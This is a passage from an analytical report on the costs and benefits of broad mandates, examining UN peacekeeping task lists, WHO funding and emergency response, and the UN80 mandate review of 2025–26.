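The correlation is still believable, and its explanation is plausible. It is based on records of what missions did, but only for 12 missions on one continent, and it concerns the tasks they attempted rather than whether they saved lives or ended wars.

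### Who sends the troops

A long mandate may also affect who carries it out. States volunteer soldiers and police for UN missions, and since 2002 non-democracies have provided more of them than democracies every year. Contribution data from 1990 to 2022 link part of this gap to mandate length. As the number of tasks rises, non-democracies increase their contributions much more than democracies do. The difference becomes statistically significant at 18 tasks. At 30 or more, a non-democracy's predicted contribution is 180 to 220 percent larger than a democracy's. The pattern holds after adjusting for changes that affected all countries in a given year.

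One explanation is that mandates with many tasks keep troops abroad longer, and that governments which depend on their armies value the UN's payments, training and prestige more than elected governments do. When the mission in the DRC received a much more complex mandate in late 2004, Pakistan raised its contribution from 1,135 troops to 3,570. But missions with many tasks also tend to need more troops, so non-democracies may just be more willing to send troops to large missions, regardless of the tasks involved.

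Western democracies draft most of the mandates, including the parts on elections and human rights. If soldiers from authoritarian states do much of the work, they may not share the drafters' goals. China, for example, has asked the Security Council to remove human rights work from mandates as China's contributions to peacekeeping have grown. This doesn't show that such troops perform worse, and without them a mission could have too few soldiers and do even less.

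### Evidence that broad missions succeed

Research on outcomes is much more favorable to broad mandates. Michael Doyle and Nicholas Sambanis found in 2006 that multidimensional missions, which combine military work with tasks such as elections and police reform, reduced the risk of renewed war more than missions that only monitored a truce or kept armies apart. Di Salvatore and colleagues cite this as evidence that mandates matter for success.

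*The Future of Peacekeeping, New Models, and Related Capabilities* (Wane, Williams and Kihara-Hunt 2024) summarizes dozens of later studies. One found that 12 of the 18 multidimensional missions completed by 2017 had achieved their major goals. Others link peacekeeping to shorter wars, fewer civilian deaths, better maternal health and more political participation by women, though some of the gains fade after the mission leaves. The UN's peacekeeping department commissioned the review, but the findings come from peer-reviewed research.

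The selection problem could bias the comparison of broad and narrow missions in either direction. A government and a rebel group that let the UN organize an election may already be more ready for peace than enemies who accept only observers, but the Security Council also often sends its largest missions to the worst wars.

Blair, Di Salvatore and Smidt (2023), in *UN Peacekeeping and Democratization in Conflict-Affected Countries*, reduce this problem by following the same countries over time. They cover all UN missions in Africa since the end of the Cold War. The quality of democracy improved when the Council gave a new or existing mission a mandate to promote democracy. The improvement was larger where the UN had more civilian staff, and it came mainly from work on elections. Cooperation with the host government helped once a peace process had begun, but not while the civil war continued.

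This is direct evidence that adding a type of task can improve an outcome. The same three researchers who found that mixed mandates hold back peacebuilding also found that one major kind of peacebuilding works. Missions with a democracy mandate pursued democracy tasks 85.5 percent of the time, so a long task list did not usually keep them from doing this work.

*A New Era* (Schumann and Bara, 2023) studies African civil wars between 1993 and 2018, many of which had regional forces or coalitions fighting alongside UN peacekeepers. UN troops reduced battlefield violence on their own, and more effectively with such a partner. The partners' mostly military forces were linked to less violence only when they worked beside a large UN mission. Schumann and Bara think the UN's wider range of tools, including mediation and material incentives, makes up for the weaknesses of a purely military approach.

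Their finding also gives some support to specialization. The combination did well partly because others did the heavy fighting, which left the UN free to do what it does best. Even when a country needs a broad effort, one organization doesn't have to provide all of it.

### How both findings can be true

Doyle and Sambanis compared multidimensional missions with narrower ones. The fragmentation study compares more mixed mandates with less mixed ones, but all 12 of its missions were multidimensional, so it can't show what would have happened if the Council had sent only ceasefire monitors.

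The two lines of research also measure different things. A mission that neglects prison reform and border control but runs a credible election and leaves behind a more democratic country would have a poor record on process and a good one on outcome.

A task may help even when peacekeepers can't carry it out. In Côte d'Ivoire, President Laurent Gbagbo refused to take part in elections from 2005 to 2009. Blair and colleagues argue that a democracy mandate in such a case shows the opposition that the UN still expects a vote, so parties and civic groups keep preparing for one. A count of completed tasks would record those years only as a failure.

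A broad mission can be better than a narrow one even if its last few tasks do harm. Suppose four possible tasks are worth 10, 6, 3 and 1 to the host country, and the extra coordination needed for each task after the first reduces the total by 2. One task gives a benefit of 10, two give 14, and three give 15, but a fourth brings the total back down to 14. A four-task mandate therefore looks successful when compared with one task and too broad when compared with three. Nobody has estimated these values for a real mission, so the best number of tasks is unknown.

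The right number of tasks probably also depends on which ones the Council combines. Chen describes research on five multidimensional missions in which success at basic security tasks, such as keeping a ceasefire and disarming fighters, helped with later tasks. Police and army reform, local government and the rule of law reinforced one another. Early elections made no meaningful difference to the success of other peacebuilding. The order of a mission's tasks may therefore matter too.

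### Shorter mandates or shared ones

By the end of 2018, 151 countries had endorsed a UN declaration that called for clear, focused and achievable mandates. In The Global Observatory in 2019, Alex Bellamy and Charles Hunt agreed that clearer priorities would help but warned against cutting tasks too quickly, because the Security Council may be unable to agree to restore a task, such as the protection of children, once it has dropped it. Standard text in mandates protects contested work because members don't have to bargain over each item again. Russia and China had already used budget talks to attack human rights posts.

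Bellamy and Hunt also suggest that Council members may not expect a mission to do everything on the list. The list gives peacekeepers authority to act if the need arises, and without it they might have to stand aside even when their leaders thought action was necessary. On this view, a mission sometimes leaves a task undone simply because it had no need to use that power. The argument is weaker if the mission's staff must report on every item or the host population takes the list as a promise.

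Chen doesn't think long mandates work well as they are, though he subtitled his report "how I learned to stop worrying and love Christmas tree mandates". He blames much of the current loss of confidence in UN missions on the tensions inside sprawling mandates, which can distract leaders from finding a political settlement. He accepts long task lists because wars have many causes and the incentives to add tasks are unlikely to change. He proposes keeping the broad mandate but giving the mission only part of the work.

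Under this modular approach, planners would sort tasks by how much impartiality they need, how long they take, and who else in the country could do them. The mission would keep work that requires neutrality, such as observing a ceasefire or helping with peace talks. UN development agencies, which are in the country before the mission arrives and stay after it leaves, would take on slower work that depends on cooperation with the government, such as strengthening ministries. The mission would fund this work from its assessed budget, which member states must pay into, so the agencies would not have to look for donors. There is a precedent in Timor-Leste, where UNDP and UNICEF carried out parts of a mission's mandate in its last years.

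This would separate conflicting tasks, which shortening a list may not do. Peacekeepers in South Sudan would no longer have to strengthen the government while protecting people from it. The approach resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to group tasks by type when assigning them to workers.

But coordination would still be needed, and some of it would now be between organizations instead of within the mission. The Security Council has no authority over the development agencies, so the Secretary-General would have to reach an agreement with each of them. The head of the mission would still be accountable for work done by other organizations' staff. In 2012 the peacekeeping department and UNDP began jointly leading the UN's work on police, justice and prisons. A 2018 assessment found some improvement but also found that the two still worked too separately.

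Wane and colleagues use the word "modular" more loosely. They list 30 models for future missions, including ceasefire monitoring, cybersecurity, natural disaster response and maritime security, and propose that the Council combine them to suit each crisis. Missions could run them alone or with partners. This approach could produce a small mission with one clear job, but unless someone limits the number of models per mission, it could also let every Council member add a favorite.

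A lack of money may force the choice. The Council writes mandates, but the General Assembly sets budgets, so a mission can keep its tasks and lose the means to carry them out. For 2018–19 the Assembly gave the mission in the DRC $38.8 million less than the Secretary-General had requested. According to Security Council Report, the mission's head told the Council that resources were shrinking while the mandate stayed the same. By October 2024 member states owed about $1.3 billion for peacekeeping. A year later, UN officials announced that they would cut about a quarter of the troops and police in nine missions over the following months, because they expected the United States to pay much less than it owed.

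These cuts were made because cash was short, not because some tasks were judged less important. They give researchers a chance to separate the effects of mandates from those of resources. If missions with unchanged mandates give up the same peacebuilding tasks that fragmented missions neglected earlier, a shortage of staff and escorts would be a likely cause in both cases. If missions with more focused mandates maintain more of their work under the same cuts, that would be stronger evidence for focused mandates than existing studies provide.

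## The World Health Organization: a universal mandate and earmarked money

The World Health Organization (WHO) has had a long task list from the start, whereas peacekeeping missions acquire theirs one resolution at a time. Delegates wrote its constitution over five weeks in New York in 1946, and it took effect on 7 April 1948. They defined health as "a state of complete physical, mental and social well-being" rather than just the absence of disease, and gave the organization the goal of the highest possible level of health for everyone. In *Making International Institutions Work*, Lall (2023) counts 22 narrower functions in the constitution, which doesn't rank them. They include coordinating international health work, giving governments technical assistance, working to eradicate diseases and proposing treaties.

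Hardly anything could count as mission creep under such a wide definition. Poor housing, unemployment and dirty air all reduce well-being, so the WHO could work on any of them without amending its constitution. Its legal mandate has stayed much the same for almost eighty years while its work has changed a great deal, so most of those changes must have causes other than the mandate, such as money and politics.

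### Changing priorities under one constitution

The first director-general, the Canadian psychiatrist Brock Chisholm, wanted to tackle malaria, tuberculosis, child health and mental health together, along with the social conditions behind them. The United States preferred technical campaigns against single diseases, partly because the broader approach sounded like socialism to Americans. The American view mostly prevailed. The WHO's largest early program, a malaria eradication campaign that ran from 1955 to 1970, failed because of drug resistance, high costs and weak local health services. A campaign against smallpox from 1967 to 1980 succeeded, and smallpox is still the only human disease ever eradicated.

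The WHO ran both the malaria and smallpox campaigns alongside its many other tasks. Each campaign had one disease and one goal, but only the smallpox campaign succeeded. Part of the difference was biological, since smallpox spreads only among people and an effective vaccine already existed. Lall also stresses the unusual freedom the smallpox staff had and their close work with local leaders and vaccinators.

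In 1978 developing countries, by then a large majority of the WHO's members, won support for a much broader goal. The Alma-Ata Declaration called for community-based primary care and "Health for All by the Year 2000". Rich countries thought this was too expensive, and the WHO settled for a short list of cheap measures such as immunization, breastfeeding and oral rehydration. The organization later added a treaty on tobacco control, which took effect in 2005.

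By then states had also created narrower bodies in the WHO's field. UNAIDS, which coordinates the UN's work on HIV, started in 1996. Gavi, which pays for vaccines in poorer countries, started in 2000, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria followed soon after. The WHO lost influence over these subjects but kept them in its mandate.

### Who decides what the WHO does

The member states meet every year as the World Health Assembly, which approves a program and budget for two years at a time. Assessed contributions, the dues that every state owes, can pay for anything in the program. Voluntary contributions come from governments, foundations and other organizations, which earmark most of the money.

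Dues once paid for most of WHO's program. In the early 1980s the largest donors, led by the United States and the United Kingdom, persuaded the Assembly to stop raising the regular budget faster than inflation. In 1985 the United States withheld its whole contribution, a quarter of that budget, over a WHO list of essential medicines that it thought would harm American drug companies. From 1993 the donors insisted on no increase at all, so inflation reduced what the dues could buy. Voluntary money had overtaken dues by then. A European aid official explained its appeal to donors: "If we don't like what happens we can vote with our cheque book."

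Voluntary contributions made up 83 percent of the WHO's $3.1 billion revenue in 2025, according to Think Global Health, a publication of the Council on Foreign Relations. About $2.5 billion of these contributions supported the program the Assembly had approved, but just 8 percent of that was fully flexible or restricted only to a broad theme. Even if all its other revenue had been flexible, the WHO could have moved at most about $700 million freely, less than a quarter of its income.

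States had promised that by 2031 their dues would fund half of the WHO's base budget, which covers its regular work. *Three Issues to Watch at WHA79*, a commentary from the Center for Global Development, reports that the share has instead fallen to 17 percent.

As a result, a task can be in the constitution and high among the Assembly's priorities but still get very little money. TWN's *The WHO's Shrinking Budget and Expanding Challenges* (2025), an AI-generated summary of a webinar published by the advocacy group Third World Network, gives emergency preparedness as an example. Donors had covered only 38 percent of the planned work in Africa and 32 percent in the Americas, while programs for access to essential health services were well funded. Removing those programs from the WHO's mandate wouldn't help emergency preparedness, because the donors who pay for them could take their money elsewhere.

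Earmarking also keeps the WHO from moving money in a crisis. The WHO has experts on most diseases, but it usually can't spend a grant for one disease on another.

A broad mandate may partly explain why donors earmark. A government that cares mostly about polio can't be sure that a general contribution to an organization with 22 functions will be spent on polio. But the British government, one of the largest donors, gives its voluntary contributions without restrictions, according to the same webinar summary.

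### The Ebola outbreak of 2014

The WHO's failure in the West African Ebola epidemic is the best-known evidence that its broad mandate weakens its focus. The disease spread through Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone and killed more than 11,000 people between 2014 and 2016. The WHO had cut its budget for outbreak and crisis response from $469 million in 2012–13 to $228 million for 2014–15. Over the five years before the outbreak, its emergency response unit shrank from 94 staff to 34.

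According to Lall, the WHO's regular budget fell by more than 20 percent between 2009–10 and 2014–15, but the emergency unit lost 64 percent of its staff. An organization that only fought outbreaks would probably not have lost so much of its outbreak staff to a budget cut of that size. The WHO's broad mandate therefore seems to have done some harm, because it let the organization protect other work at the expense of emergencies.

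Donors had a large say in which work to protect. Margaret Chan, the director-general at the time, complained in September 2014 that the budget was "highly earmarked, so it is driven by what I call donor interests". After the 2009 influenza pandemic, a committee of experts had recommended a $100 million reserve fund and a workforce ready to deploy in a crisis, but powerful member states did not back the idea.

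Budget cuts do less to explain the WHO's most criticized mistake, its delay in raising the alarm about Ebola. Guinea reported the outbreak in March 2014, but the WHO did not declare an international emergency until August, when about 1,000 people had died. Many observers blamed the WHO's deference to West African governments, which had played down the outbreak. Declaring an emergency costs very little, although a larger staff might have given Margaret Chan, the director-general, better information.

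A body that dealt only with outbreaks would have faced the same governments, but it might have been more willing to offend them because it wouldn't have needed their health ministries' cooperation on other work, as the WHO does. A broad mandate could plausibly cause delay in this way, but the reviews of the outbreak don't isolate the mandate's effect.

The WHO's six regional offices are another possible cause. A committee dominated by the region's health ministries governs each office, so the office for Africa answered to some of the same ministries whose outbreak reports it had to judge. This problem of divided authority could also arise in an organization with a single task.

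Weak national health systems also mattered. The International Health Regulations, a treaty on diseases that cross borders, require states to be able to detect and report outbreaks. Many states had not built the laboratories and surveillance systems they needed, and the WHO cannot punish them for it.

An independent panel led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam in Britain, reviewed the response in 2015. It concluded that the WHO lacked the capacity and organizational culture to run a full emergency operation. It criticized the late declaration but also blamed governments for neglecting their duties under the regulations and for keeping the WHO's dues frozen. The panel considered giving emergency response to a new agency but recommended strengthening the WHO instead.

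In 2016 the Assembly approved a Health Emergencies Programme with its own budget and staff and a single chain of command from headquarters to country offices. An independent committee oversees the programme and reports to the Assembly. The reform did not narrow the mandate, but it grouped the emergency tasks under managers who handled nothing else.

When COVID-19 emerged, the WHO had a dedicated emergency team, but it still took a month to declare an international emergency after receiving reports of cases in Wuhan. By then the virus had reached 18 countries. A panel the Assembly set up found that the declaration should have come sooner. It blamed the International Health Regulations, which constrain rapid action, and argued that the WHO needed more independence from governments. Because the delay happened again after the WHO had reorganized its emergency work, a lack of focus probably wasn't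 the main cause of slow declarations, though it remains a better explanation for the thin staffing in 2014.

### Gavi, the Global Fund and freedom from state interference

Lall compares the WHO with UNAIDS, Gavi and the Global Fund. All four are based in Geneva, work worldwide and answer to boards of similar size. He measures their performance using evaluations by donor governments, and their independence using formal rules and a survey of officials.

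| Organization | Field | Average donor rating | Formal independence | Independence in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | All of health | −0.49 | 4.0 | 1.39 |
| UNAIDS | One disease | −0.57 | 4.5 | 1.10 |
| Gavi | Vaccines | 1.49 | 2.0 | 3.61 |
| Global Fund | Three diseases | 0.83 | 2.0 | 3.16 |

Higher numbers mean better ratings in the ratings column and more independence in the last two columns. UNAIDS, in the second row, deals with a single disease but does slightly worse than the WHO, which weakens what would otherwise seem strong evidence for narrow mandates.

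Lall attributes the difference to freedom from state interference, not to breadth of mandate. At the WHO, governments control the agenda, and because they usually decide by consensus, one powerful state can block a proposal. At Gavi and the Global Fund, panels of outside experts assess grant applications, and the boards nearly always accept their advice. In its first decade, Gavi's board rejected two of several hundred recommendations. Both boards also include charities, companies and foundations, which often side with the staff.

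UNAIDS is the best evidence for separating the two explanations, because it has a narrow field but little freedom in practice. Donors and the UN agencies that sponsor it control its agenda, and those agencies often run their HIV programs without coordinating them. UNAIDS is still an imperfect test, because its task of managing six or more larger agencies is unusually hard.

Lall's measure of breadth counts the policy areas in which an organization works. Health is one area, so all four organizations get the same score, and the measure can't show whether breadth explains differences in their performance. In his wider study of several dozen organizations, he finds little evidence that a narrower range of policy areas improves performance.

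Gavi's history also gives his view some support. In 2005 its staff persuaded a divided board to pay for clinics, training and public information as well as vaccines. The United States traditionally favored a narrower approach, but the staff argued that vaccination campaigns would not last without working health systems. Gavi later led COVAX, the effort to distribute COVID-19 vaccines fairly, which had shipped 1.2 billion doses by early 2022. Gavi kept its good reputation as its work grew, but it had much more money to spend.

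The four organizations differ in other ways that could explain much of the gap. Gavi and the Global Fund mainly give grants for proven products, such as vaccines, HIV drugs and mosquito nets, and they can count what the grants buy. Gavi estimates that its programs immunized 764 million children and prevented 13.8 million deaths between 2000 and 2018. It is harder to count the deaths that a WHO treatment guideline prevents. Donors may therefore give the two funds higher ratings partly because their success is more visible.

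The funds also rely on the WHO to check the quality of vaccines and medicines and to publish guidelines on their use. If narrow bodies do well partly because a broad one supplies the standards they need, a world with only narrow bodies might work less well than these ratings imply.

A broad mandate may also lead donors to interfere. A donor to Gavi knows that its money will pay for immunization, so it can leave the details to experts. A donor to the WHO has no such assurance and may earmark its money for that reason. If so, a narrow mandate would help by making donors willing to give up control. The experience of UNAIDS suggests that a narrow mandate isn't enough to free an organization from donor control, but it may still help.

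### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the United States, the WHO's largest government donor, announced that it would leave. The WHO had proposed a base budget of $5.3 billion for 2026–27, and in May 2025 the Assembly approved $4.2 billion, or 21 percent less. Management cut the divisions at headquarters from 11 to six and the departments from 67 to 36. By the end of the year the WHO had 8,569 staff, almost 10 percent fewer than before.

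Think Global Health lists some of the work the WHO stopped or handed to others. The WHO no longer directly leads the science in certain tuberculosis and newborn health trials, though it still sets standards for trials. In humanitarian crises, it left some work on sexual and reproductive health to the UN's population and children's agencies. Others now handle the logistics of transferring technology to vaccine and drug manufacturers in more countries. The WHO also moved some disease surveillance to Germany.

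These choices mostly follow the sensible rule of keeping standards and coordination and letting others deliver services. They narrowed the WHO's activities but not its mandate, since the constitution still contains all 22 functions. Governments also kept adding tasks. Health Policy Watch's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly* reports that the Assembly of May 2026 adopted 13 new resolutions and more than 20 decisions, on subjects from stroke to precision medicine. The United States was absent for the first time.

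It is hard to judge from these cuts whether a narrower WHO works better, because it lost money and staff along with tasks. If its remaining work gets worse, the shortage of money would be an obvious explanation. But if the work improves despite the shortage, that would be good evidence that narrowing its focus helped.

An Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) soon tested the smaller organization. Contributions to the WHO's emergency reserve fund had fallen by more than 30 percent in 2025. At the Executive Board in May 2026, Britain warned that the emergencies program did not have enough resources. Yet the WHO declared an international emergency on 17 May, much earlier in the epidemic than it had in 2014. By 17 November the DRC had more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths, according to WHO (2026).

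The virus also reached Uganda, which stopped it quickly. The WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) records no new cases there between 16 July and the committee's meeting in late August. The DRC and Uganda dealt with the same reduced WHO, so the difference between them must come largely from local conditions. Cullinan (2026), in *Six Months Into Ebola Bundibugyo Outbreak, Conflict Is Biggest Obstacle To Response*, reports that the WHO names armed conflict as one of the biggest obstacles in the DRC. The cuts may still have done harm, because a country at war probably needs outside help more than Uganda did. The epidemic shows that an early declaration and a specialized emergency program aren't enough to contain Ebola.

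### The proposal for a "lean WHO"

While the WHO was making these cuts, Baker, Bonnifield and Madan Keller (2025), in *A Lean World Health Organization for the Global Good*, argued that it was cutting without a plan. Their brief for CGD noted that every region faced nearly the same reduction, of 14 to 15 percent, which looked to them like an effort to keep all the members equally happy. They wanted the WHO to concentrate on three things that no other body can do as well:

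- leading and convening governments on health
- protecting the world against outbreaks
- producing global public goods, such as guidelines, standards and data, that every country can use

Under one proposal, the WHO would give up almost all of its technical assistance to individual countries, except for help with outbreaks. Supporters of the proposal argue that universities, charities and consultants could do this work more cheaply, and that it distracts the WHO because country offices constantly have to apply for grants and hire temporary staff. At the time, the WHO had 4,584 people in 153 country offices.

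The plan would mainly narrow what the WHO does, not the range of diseases it covers. Baker and colleagues count its coverage of all health topics among its strengths, but they also want to control the growth of its mandate. The Assembly asks for new reports every year, and these requests never expire. Under the plan, each resolution would lapse unless states renewed it, and a committee of governments would draw up an annual list of work to drop. These changes would make it easier to end tasks, something the IMF's directors have also found hard to do.

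When Baker and colleagues wrote, the WHO was still $1.5 billion short of its reduced budget, a gap of 35 percent. They calculated the effect of protecting headquarters and the global technical centers from any further cuts, which would then fall on the regions and countries.

| Scenario | Cut in Africa | Cut in the other five regions | Total cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new money | 50% | 50% | 35% |
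| No new money, Africa partly protected | 20% | 69% | 35% |
| Some extra money early, Africa partly protected | 20% | 45% | 25% |

In CGD's *A Lean World Health Organization for the Global Good*, a collection of replies to the brief, four health specialists objected to different parts of the plan. Zainab Naimy, a former WHO official, argued that guidelines are useful and credible only if people who know local conditions help to write them, and that country offices supply much of that knowledge. Nadia Yakhelef of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC) worried about early warning. She wrote that the WHO is often the only body with a constant presence in places such as Sudan and Syria, so closing its offices there would leave it unable to detect outbreaks where they are most dangerous. She wanted to keep the full range of services in fragile states and make deeper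 cuts in richer ones.

Both objections concern economies of scope. If country offices produce information that headquarters needs for its guidelines and outbreak alerts, removing those offices would weaken the functions the plan is meant to protect. Baker and colleagues agreed that global work needs country experience, but thought the WHO could get it more cheaply from outside experts and officials. Neither side compared guidelines written with and without the help of country offices, which would decide the matter.

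Claire Chaumont, who also used to work for the WHO, supported a narrower organization but thought that Baker and colleagues had confused functions with subjects when they warned of "scope creep" into climate change, pollution, tobacco and alcohol. She replied that the WHO can set standards on these subjects without running projects, as it did with its 2021 air quality guidelines. Baker and colleagues found this convincing as long as the WHO stayed out of direct response. Peter Singer, a former adviser to the director-general, wanted the WHO to choose its work by measurable results in countries. But that could favor tasks that are easy to count over some of the WHO's most useful work, which is hard to measure.

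The WHO avoided the drastic choices in the table because more money arrived. In May 2026 the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told member states that the WHO had funding for 90 percent of its core budget, according to APA News' *WHO chief calls for new global health architecture amid crisis*. Its finances were still poor, since it had spent $3.4 billion in 2025 and taken in $3.1 billion.

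### Who decides what is "core"

By 2026 the WHO had sorted its activities into groups such as "protect and enhance the core" and "scale down and stop". CGD welcomed the plan as written but found that the cuts did not follow it. Headquarters, which does most of the global work, took the largest cut, 16 percent. Its share of staff was due to fall by 2.5 percentage points by mid-2026, while the share in regional and country offices grew. CGD could not tell whether management or the member states were responsible.

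This criticism is fair only if headquarters work is the WHO's core work, and most members seem to think it isn't. When the WHO asked states to choose budget priorities, eight of the ten they chose mentioned direct support to countries. By that list, the WHO protected what its members wanted. Baker and colleagues knew about the survey and thought the leadership should overrule it, because each state defends the services it receives and nobody defends the work that benefits everyone. That is a real danger, but poor countries may also value direct support more than Washington think tanks do.

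According to the webinar summary, TWN goes further and argues that the idea of "core functions" has no basis in the WHO's constitution and comes from the organization's own reinterpretations in the 2000s. It says people who want a small WHO use the idea to rule out responding to emergencies, strengthening health systems and regulating harmful industries.

The historical point is sound, because the constitution lists the WHO's functions without ranking them. Any selection from the list is therefore a political choice. But the WHO has to choose, since it has never had enough money for all 22 functions. If the Assembly doesn't set priorities, donors will set them through their earmarks. The political nature of the choice is a good reason for member states to vote on a list of priorities rather than go without one.

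### Reform of the global health system

The Assembly of May 2026 also began a review of how the WHO, Gavi, the Global Fund and other health organizations fit together. The review is meant to reduce duplication as aid declines, but the resolution bars it from proposing mergers or changes to any organization's mandate. CGD reports that an April draft did not include this restriction, and suspects late lobbying. It wants a smaller group of donor and recipient governments to prepare an alternative.

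A task force of 14 member states, co-chaired by Germany and China, is carrying out the review with UN agencies and the health funds. *Global Health Architecture* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) describes the task force's mandate as cautious and reports that aid workers and researchers at a Geneva conference in November called for better care for patients instead of new organization charts. International health aid may fall by more than half from its pandemic peak by 2030. An interim report was circulating informally by early December and contained "nothing sensational", according to an AI-generated summary of International Health Policies' *IHP news 909* (2026).

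The WHO is also choosing a new leader. Think Global Health's *WHO Elections* argues that reforming the organization requires confronting its internal structure and its growing operational role. *Are WHO Member States Ready For Fundamental Change?* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that seven candidates for director-general were due to meet member states on 18 and 19 November 2026 to explain what they would change. The field should narrow to three by the end of January. The Assembly will elect one of them in May 2027, at the meeting where it is also due to consider the task force's work.

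## The United Nations mandate review of 2025 and 2026

The United Nations, unlike the World Health Assembly, has put mandates themselves under review, including those its main political bodies have issued since 1946. Those bodies add tasks every year and seldom formally end any, so the UN is a good place to look for harm from accumulated old mandates.

Secretary-General António Guterres launched a reform program called UN80 in March 2025, when the organization was short of money and nearing its eightieth anniversary. As part of the program's work on mandates, his staff released the UN Secretary-General's *Mandate implementation review* (2025) that July. They studied how states create, carry out and review mandates, and deliberately did not judge whether any particular mandate was worth having.

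### How the UN counted its mandates

The staff mostly counted documents. The General Assembly, the Security Council, the Economic and Social Council and their subsidiary bodies had adopted more than 40,000 resolutions, decisions and presidential statements. The staff considered a document still active if it appeared in the proposed program budget for 2026 or the peacekeeping budget for 2025–26, because UN departments and offices cite mandates to justify the money they request. Nearly 4,000 documents, about a tenth of the total, met this test.

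More than 85 percent of the active mandates contain no instructions on when to review or end them. Departments also cite some mandates that seem to have lapsed, about 50 times in all. One example is the set of development targets that states had meant to reach by 2015.

States do drop subjects and close forums, however. More than 30 percent of the subjects on which the Assembly passed resolutions in 1990 still received them in 2024, so up to 70 percent did not. Over the past decade, states closed more than 50 committees and other forums and created more than 60. The yearly number of resolutions has mostly leveled off, but the texts keep growing. In 2024 they averaged more than 3,000 words, nearly three times the average length thirty years earlier.

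Mandates also generate meetings and reports. In 2024 the UN held 27,000 meetings and its Secretariat published more than 1,100 reports, nearly 65 percent of which had fewer than 2,000 downloads each. Direct costs such as editing and translation came to more than $360 million, over 10 percent of the regular budget, not counting research and drafting. But the regular budget is only 5 percent of the whole UN system's resources, so these direct costs are roughly half of one percent of the total. Cutting them would help the Secretariat but would do little for the agencies that deliver food or vaccines.

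Several departments often cite the same mandate to support separate budget requests. About half of the development mandates in the program budget are cited by more than one department or office, as are about a third of those in peace and security. These departments and offices could be duplicating one another's work or handling different parts of a large task.

### Why the 2006 review failed

States had attempted such a review before, after world leaders at a 2005 summit called for one covering all mandates more than five years old. The Secretary-General's 2006 report identified four problems: too many reports, overlap among the bodies that issue mandates, duplication among those that carry them out, and a gap between tasks and funding. States then took up mandates one at a time, a process the UN Secretary-General now describes as "ultimately unmanageable". According to *UN80 Mandate Review*,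 a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, the process collapsed because states were politically divided and had taken on too much, and it left them trusting each other less.

Reviewing mandates one at a time is hard because each has sponsors who would notice its loss, while the small saving from ending it is spread across all member states. An outdated request for a report may also be the last official sign of UN concern for a small country's problem. A review of thousands of mandates can therefore cause many disputes and save very little money.

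In 2025 Guterres proposed changing the procedures instead. The states leading the talks took the same approach, which let negotiations start without anyone having to defend a favorite mandate. It also postponed the decisions on which the 2006 review had failed.

### What the Assembly adopted

On 31 March 2026 the General Assembly passed *Mandate creation, implementation and review for an efficient and effective United Nations* (UN General Assembly, 2026) by 168 votes to 4. The resolution adopted many of Guterres's proposals in a weaker form.

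| Subject | What Guterres proposed in 2025 | What the Assembly agreed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks | Add none without new money or an equal cut elsewhere | Sponsors supply a short note on aims, existing mandates and likely cost; states fund tasks that existing budgets cannot absorb |
| Who does the work | Let the Secretary-General assign tasks more freely | The Secretary-General helps assign tasks, within what each political body has decided |
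| Meetings and reports | Request fewer and combine similar ones | Request only those a resolution needs; the Secretary-General reviews all of his reports |
| Review | Review all mandates regularly | Put a review clause in every new or renewed mandate |
| Ending | Put expiry clauses in new resolutions | Add retirement clauses "as appropriate" |

The review clause is the firmest new requirement, but states can choose whether to include a timetable, indicators and criteria in it. The Assembly only encourages a review cycle of three to five years, and the resolution sets no penalty for leaving the clause out. It also confirms that a mandate without an end date stays valid until staff have fully carried it out or states decide otherwise.

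The Assembly agreed to examine its existing mandates, a task states failed to complete in 2006. It exempted mandates that come from the UN Charter, set universal norms, create institutions or concern current threats to peace, unless states agree otherwise. These exemptions protect much of the UN's most important work, but states could argue that many other mandates also set norms.

Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Russia voted against the resolution. The United Nations' *UN General Assembly adopts landmark resolution* (2026) records that Nicaragua objected to the rushed pace and thought the text gave the Secretariat too much latitude in evaluating mandates. Russia, which had requested the vote, was unhappy with how the working group had handled a sensitive subject. Neither country defended the accumulation of mandates. Pakistan also called the timetable unrealistic, and China wanted reform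 to respect developing countries' priorities, above all sustainable development. Delegates from small states were among the most enthusiastic supporters, because every additional report and negotiation takes up the time of their very small staffs.

### Few changes so far

The first results are mostly tools that states may use or ignore. Brattested and Wallace (2026), in *Progress Report by the Co-Chairs of the Ad Hoc Working Group*, told the Assembly on 3 September that they had issued templates and model clauses in May and received the first note from a sponsor within days. In August they proposed, as guidance, three main criteria for judging an old mandate: whether it has met its objectives, what effect it has had, and how well it fits with related mandates. The body that created a mandate would normally review it, and groups of states could volunteer for trial reviews. The working group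 would coordinate the reviews but not act as a central reviewer.

Under this arrangement, the states that own the mandates keep control of them, but the people who wrote a mandate decide whether it should end. They know the subject best and also have the most reason to keep the mandate.

The Secretariat has meanwhile reviewed its own reports. The United Nations' *Ad hoc Working Group on Mandate Implementation Review*, an automatic transcript of a July 2026 meeting, contains the findings. Staff examined more than 600 series of reports and judged that most needed no change. They thought fewer than 5 percent could be combined with others and about 10 percent could change in frequency or format. These changes and tighter drafting would save an estimated 700,000 words in 2026. Japan's delegate asked what share of the total that was. It is around 6 percent, based on the 2024 figures of 1,100 reports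 and about 11,300 words for a typical one.

The American delegate found the percentages "a bit underwhelming", the New Zealand delegate called them a slow start, and the British delegate wanted more. Several delegations also asked which reports the Secretariat had in mind, since it had not supplied a list.

Guterres told the Assembly in September that UN80 had entered a phase of decisions and implementation, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls on states to carry forward UN80 Initiative* (2026). The Center on International Cooperation's *High-Level Week Is Over, Now the Real Work Begins* describes the choice facing states as implementation or "a filing exercise". Guterres's list of inactive, duplicative or completed mandates is due by the end of December 2026, when his term expires, so his successor will have to persuade states to act on it. The working group must finish by the end of April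 2027.

### Mandates, money or management?

By contrast, Chile's delegate concluded from the small percentages that the UN has some specific overlaps but no general problem of duplication. If that is right, most of the UN's inefficiency may come from donors who scatter their money and managers who fail to divide the work, rather than from the long list of mandates.

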